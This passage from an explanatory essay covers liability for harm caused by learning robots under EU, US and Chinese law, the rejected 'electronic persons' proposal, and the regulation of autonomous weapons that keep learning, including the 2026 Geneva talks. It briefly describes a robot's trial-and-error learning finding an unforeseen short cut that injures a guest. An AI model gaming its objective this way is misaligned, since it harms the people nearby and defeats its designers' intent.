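Separately, the guest can sue the manufacturer of the robot and, if the fault lies in the learned policy, the company that supplied that policy as a component. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order them to disclose evidence. They may object that the records kept under the Machinery Regulation exist only to show authorities that the machine complies, and courts will have to settle how the two laws fit together. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the companies withhold evidence after such an order, or if she shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect was likely.

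The developer will probably argue that nobody could have predicted the short cut, but that won't help much, because researchers have known for years that trial-and-error learning finds methods its designers didn't think of. The kind of defect was therefore discoverable, even if this particular short cut wasn't. A better argument would be that the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect, since human waiters also spill soup, though the directive doesn't specify how a court should compare the two.

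The developer might also blame the firm for setting the tables too close together. The firm's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the guest, although the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the firm later. This is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands, because the guest gets paid before the companies settle how to divide the cost.

But if the firm substantially modified the robot outside the developer's control and put it back to work, it counts as a manufacturer and is liable without fault for defects in the part it changed. If it only ignored a warning about narrow gaps, the guest can sue it for negligence under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The supervisor isn't a manufacturer, and in most countries her employer would be liable for her ordinary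 mistakes.

The directive covers the guest's arm, and also her ruined phone unless she uses it only for work. It doesn't cover the firm's own broken bowls. If the firm had bought the robot before 9 December 2026, the older directive would normally apply, and the developer's defence that the robot was safe when sold would be much stronger.

### Electronic persons

In a resolution passed by 396 votes to 123 on 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to study, among other options, a more radical solution: a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause.

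A company is already a legal person, although it has no mind, and can own money, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit. If the canteen robot were a legal person too, with its own fund or insurance, the guest could claim against it without finding out whose lapse had caused the accident. Supporters of legal personhood for robots thought this would fill the gap that Matthias had described.

More than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected to the proposal in a 2018 open letter, arguing that it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots can do. They wrote that an electronic person would have no humans directing it, as a company does. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, had warned of moral hazard in 2017. A robot owns only what people give it, so a manufacturer could put 10,000 euros into the robot's fund and owe nothing more if the robot caused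 a million euros of damage. Makers would then have less reason to prevent accidents.

The objection about money is stronger because it holds however clever robots become. A law could require a bigger fund or compulsory insurance, but lawmakers can require the owner to buy insurance without making the robot a legal person. The Commission never proposed the new status. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that the status was unnecessary, and Parliament itself took the same view in October 2020. The new Product Liability Directive is instead designed to give injured people a company they can sue.

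### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal law on learning robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, has no specific standard for robotics and relies mainly on the employer's general duty to remove recognised hazards. A scalded guest would sue under state law. In many states she would have to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design, which means paying experts to explain what a better-trained policy would have done. Robotaxis are regulated more closely. Some states, such as California, require permits, and the federal road safety agency requires companies to report certain crashes.

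American makers can therefore sell a new robot without waiting for an assessor, but they may have to pay large damages if it causes harm. Courts decide slowly and one case at a time, but they can respond to failures that no regulator foresaw.

China relies more on standards and administration. Its new national standards for humanoids are only recommendations, and it also has a scheme for registering the robots. Registration can help investigators establish which robot hurt someone and who was responsible for that robot, which outsiders couldn't always tell from the videos of 2026. It doesn't make the robot easier to predict, and it helps with learned behaviour only if the record also shows which version of the robot's learned policy was running.

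Chinese civil law makes producers pay for damage from defective products. If they discover a defect after the sale, they have to warn customers, recall the product or take other steps. Local governments have added rules for driverless cars. Shenzhen's rules, adopted in 2022, require the owner or manager of a fully driverless car that is at fault to pay the victim. The owner or manager can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. In the canteen example, that rule would make the catering firm pay first, whereas under the EU directive the guest would claim compensation from the manufacturer.

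### Is a learning weapon too unpredictable to be lawful?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't cover weapons, and the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main limits on weapons come from the laws of war, which include a rule about predictability. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, forbids attacks with weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects people can't limit as the law requires. It also requires its members to review new weapons before using them.

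Critics conclude that this rules out at least some weapons that use machine learning. A review depends on tests, which are poor evidence of how a weapon will behave in different conditions. War constantly produces such conditions, and enemies create them on purpose by painting, hiding or disguising things. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, the function that later chooses a target will differ from the one the reviewers approved.

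Defenders reply that the rule concerns a weapon's effects, not its inner workings. Shells scatter and missiles go astray, but they are lawful if commanders know roughly how inaccurate they are and allow for it. A commander can also restrict a weapon with learned behaviour to a small area, a short time and one type of target. In a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships, the weapon's effects are limited even if nobody can predict which ship it will pick.

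The defenders are right that learning doesn't by itself make a weapon unlawful, but their comparison with shells is weaker. Engineers know why shells scatter, and the scatter doesn't depend on what the target looks like, whereas a learning weapon's errors can. By the 3/n rule, a weapon that made no wrongful strikes in 3,000 test engagements could still have an error rate of up to 0.1 percent, or ten wrongful strikes in 10,000 uses. That limit holds only where the battlefield resembles the test range. A weapon that no longer learns once deployed, and is used against radar stations in a desert, might pass a fair review, but one that searches for fighters in a city and keeps retraining itself should not.

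The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC defends a draft clause that would prohibit using weapons whose effects in an attack people can't anticipate and limit. It also calls for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which they wouldn't endanger civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender.

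For other targets, the ICRC would allow only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, which this rule would exclude. Between the weapon's launch and its arrival, the bus may go back to carrying passengers without looking any different, while a tank remains a military target. The restriction simplifies the weapon's task instead of relying on the machine to judge better, much as the firm does when it fences off the stove.

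### The American directive

The United States regulates its own autonomous weapons through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may do this by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot.

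Developers have to test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials review most new types of autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces use them. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it has to go through testing again.

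This last rule suits the problem of learning after deployment well, since a robot's learned policy needs new evidence once it changes. The rule would make continuous learning in combat almost impossible, because nobody could complete the tests between engagements. But the directive is a department's internal policy, which the department can change or waive, and it binds no other country.

### What happened in Geneva

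Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group (the GGE on LAWS), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. On 4 September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the final definition depends on what a system is capable of, not on its purpose, according to a United Nations transcript. A maker therefore can't avoid the definition by saying that it designed a drone for something else.

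The group adopted its report that evening. It states that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the laws of war, a milder version of the campaigners' demand for "meaningful human control". The final report omits the wording on predictability. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records that Brazil, Norway and Ireland all regretted the loss of passages on reliability, predictability and traceability. It also records the ICRC's statement that the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text.

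The group also failed to agree on how to treat weapons that change. Norway had wanted a person to authorise any important change to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland regretted the lack of a duty to repeat the legal review after a modification. The United States said the group needed more time to settle when and how such reviews should happen. For learning weapons, this may be the most important omission, because a review is of little use if the weapon can change afterwards without another one.

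Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to start negotiating a treaty at the convention's review conference in November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference ended on 21 November. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding.

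### The case against a new treaty

States that resist a treaty still accept limits on machines that kill. Russia told the September meeting that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons with AI, that human control helps to ensure compliance, and that each state should choose the form of that control. It saw no convincing reason for extra bans and argued that such weapons could reduce the harm war does. A weapon that recognises a tank more reliably than a frightened gunner would save lives, but armies seldom publish evidence of whether present weapons do so.

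Turkey objects to any reading of "control" that would require constant direct supervision. It argues that a person can authorise the mission and set its limits beforehand, and the weapon can then act within them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept this in principle if the people who set the limits understand the weapon. India warns against stigmatising a young technology and points out that states face different threats. A country with a hostile neighbour may not want to give up a defence that the neighbour is free to build.

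Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules one day, made the most practical argument, that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons refused to join. The ban on anti-personnel mines offers evidence for both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but many other countries destroyed their stocks, and using mines became much harder to defend politically. Then in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave the ban because they no longer felt safe without mines.

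The claim that existing law is enough is the weakest part of the case. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it sets no number of tests, no acceptable error rate and no clear rule on what happens when a weapon retrains itself. In den Bosch, quoted by ThePrint, describes the opposing view that accountability has gaps because the laws of war bind states and individuals, not machines. A treaty could help without binding machines, by requiring states to freeze a weapon's policy after review or to test it again after every change, as the American directive already does. States that apply such a rule at home would give up little by agreeing to it in Geneva, except the freedom to drop it later.
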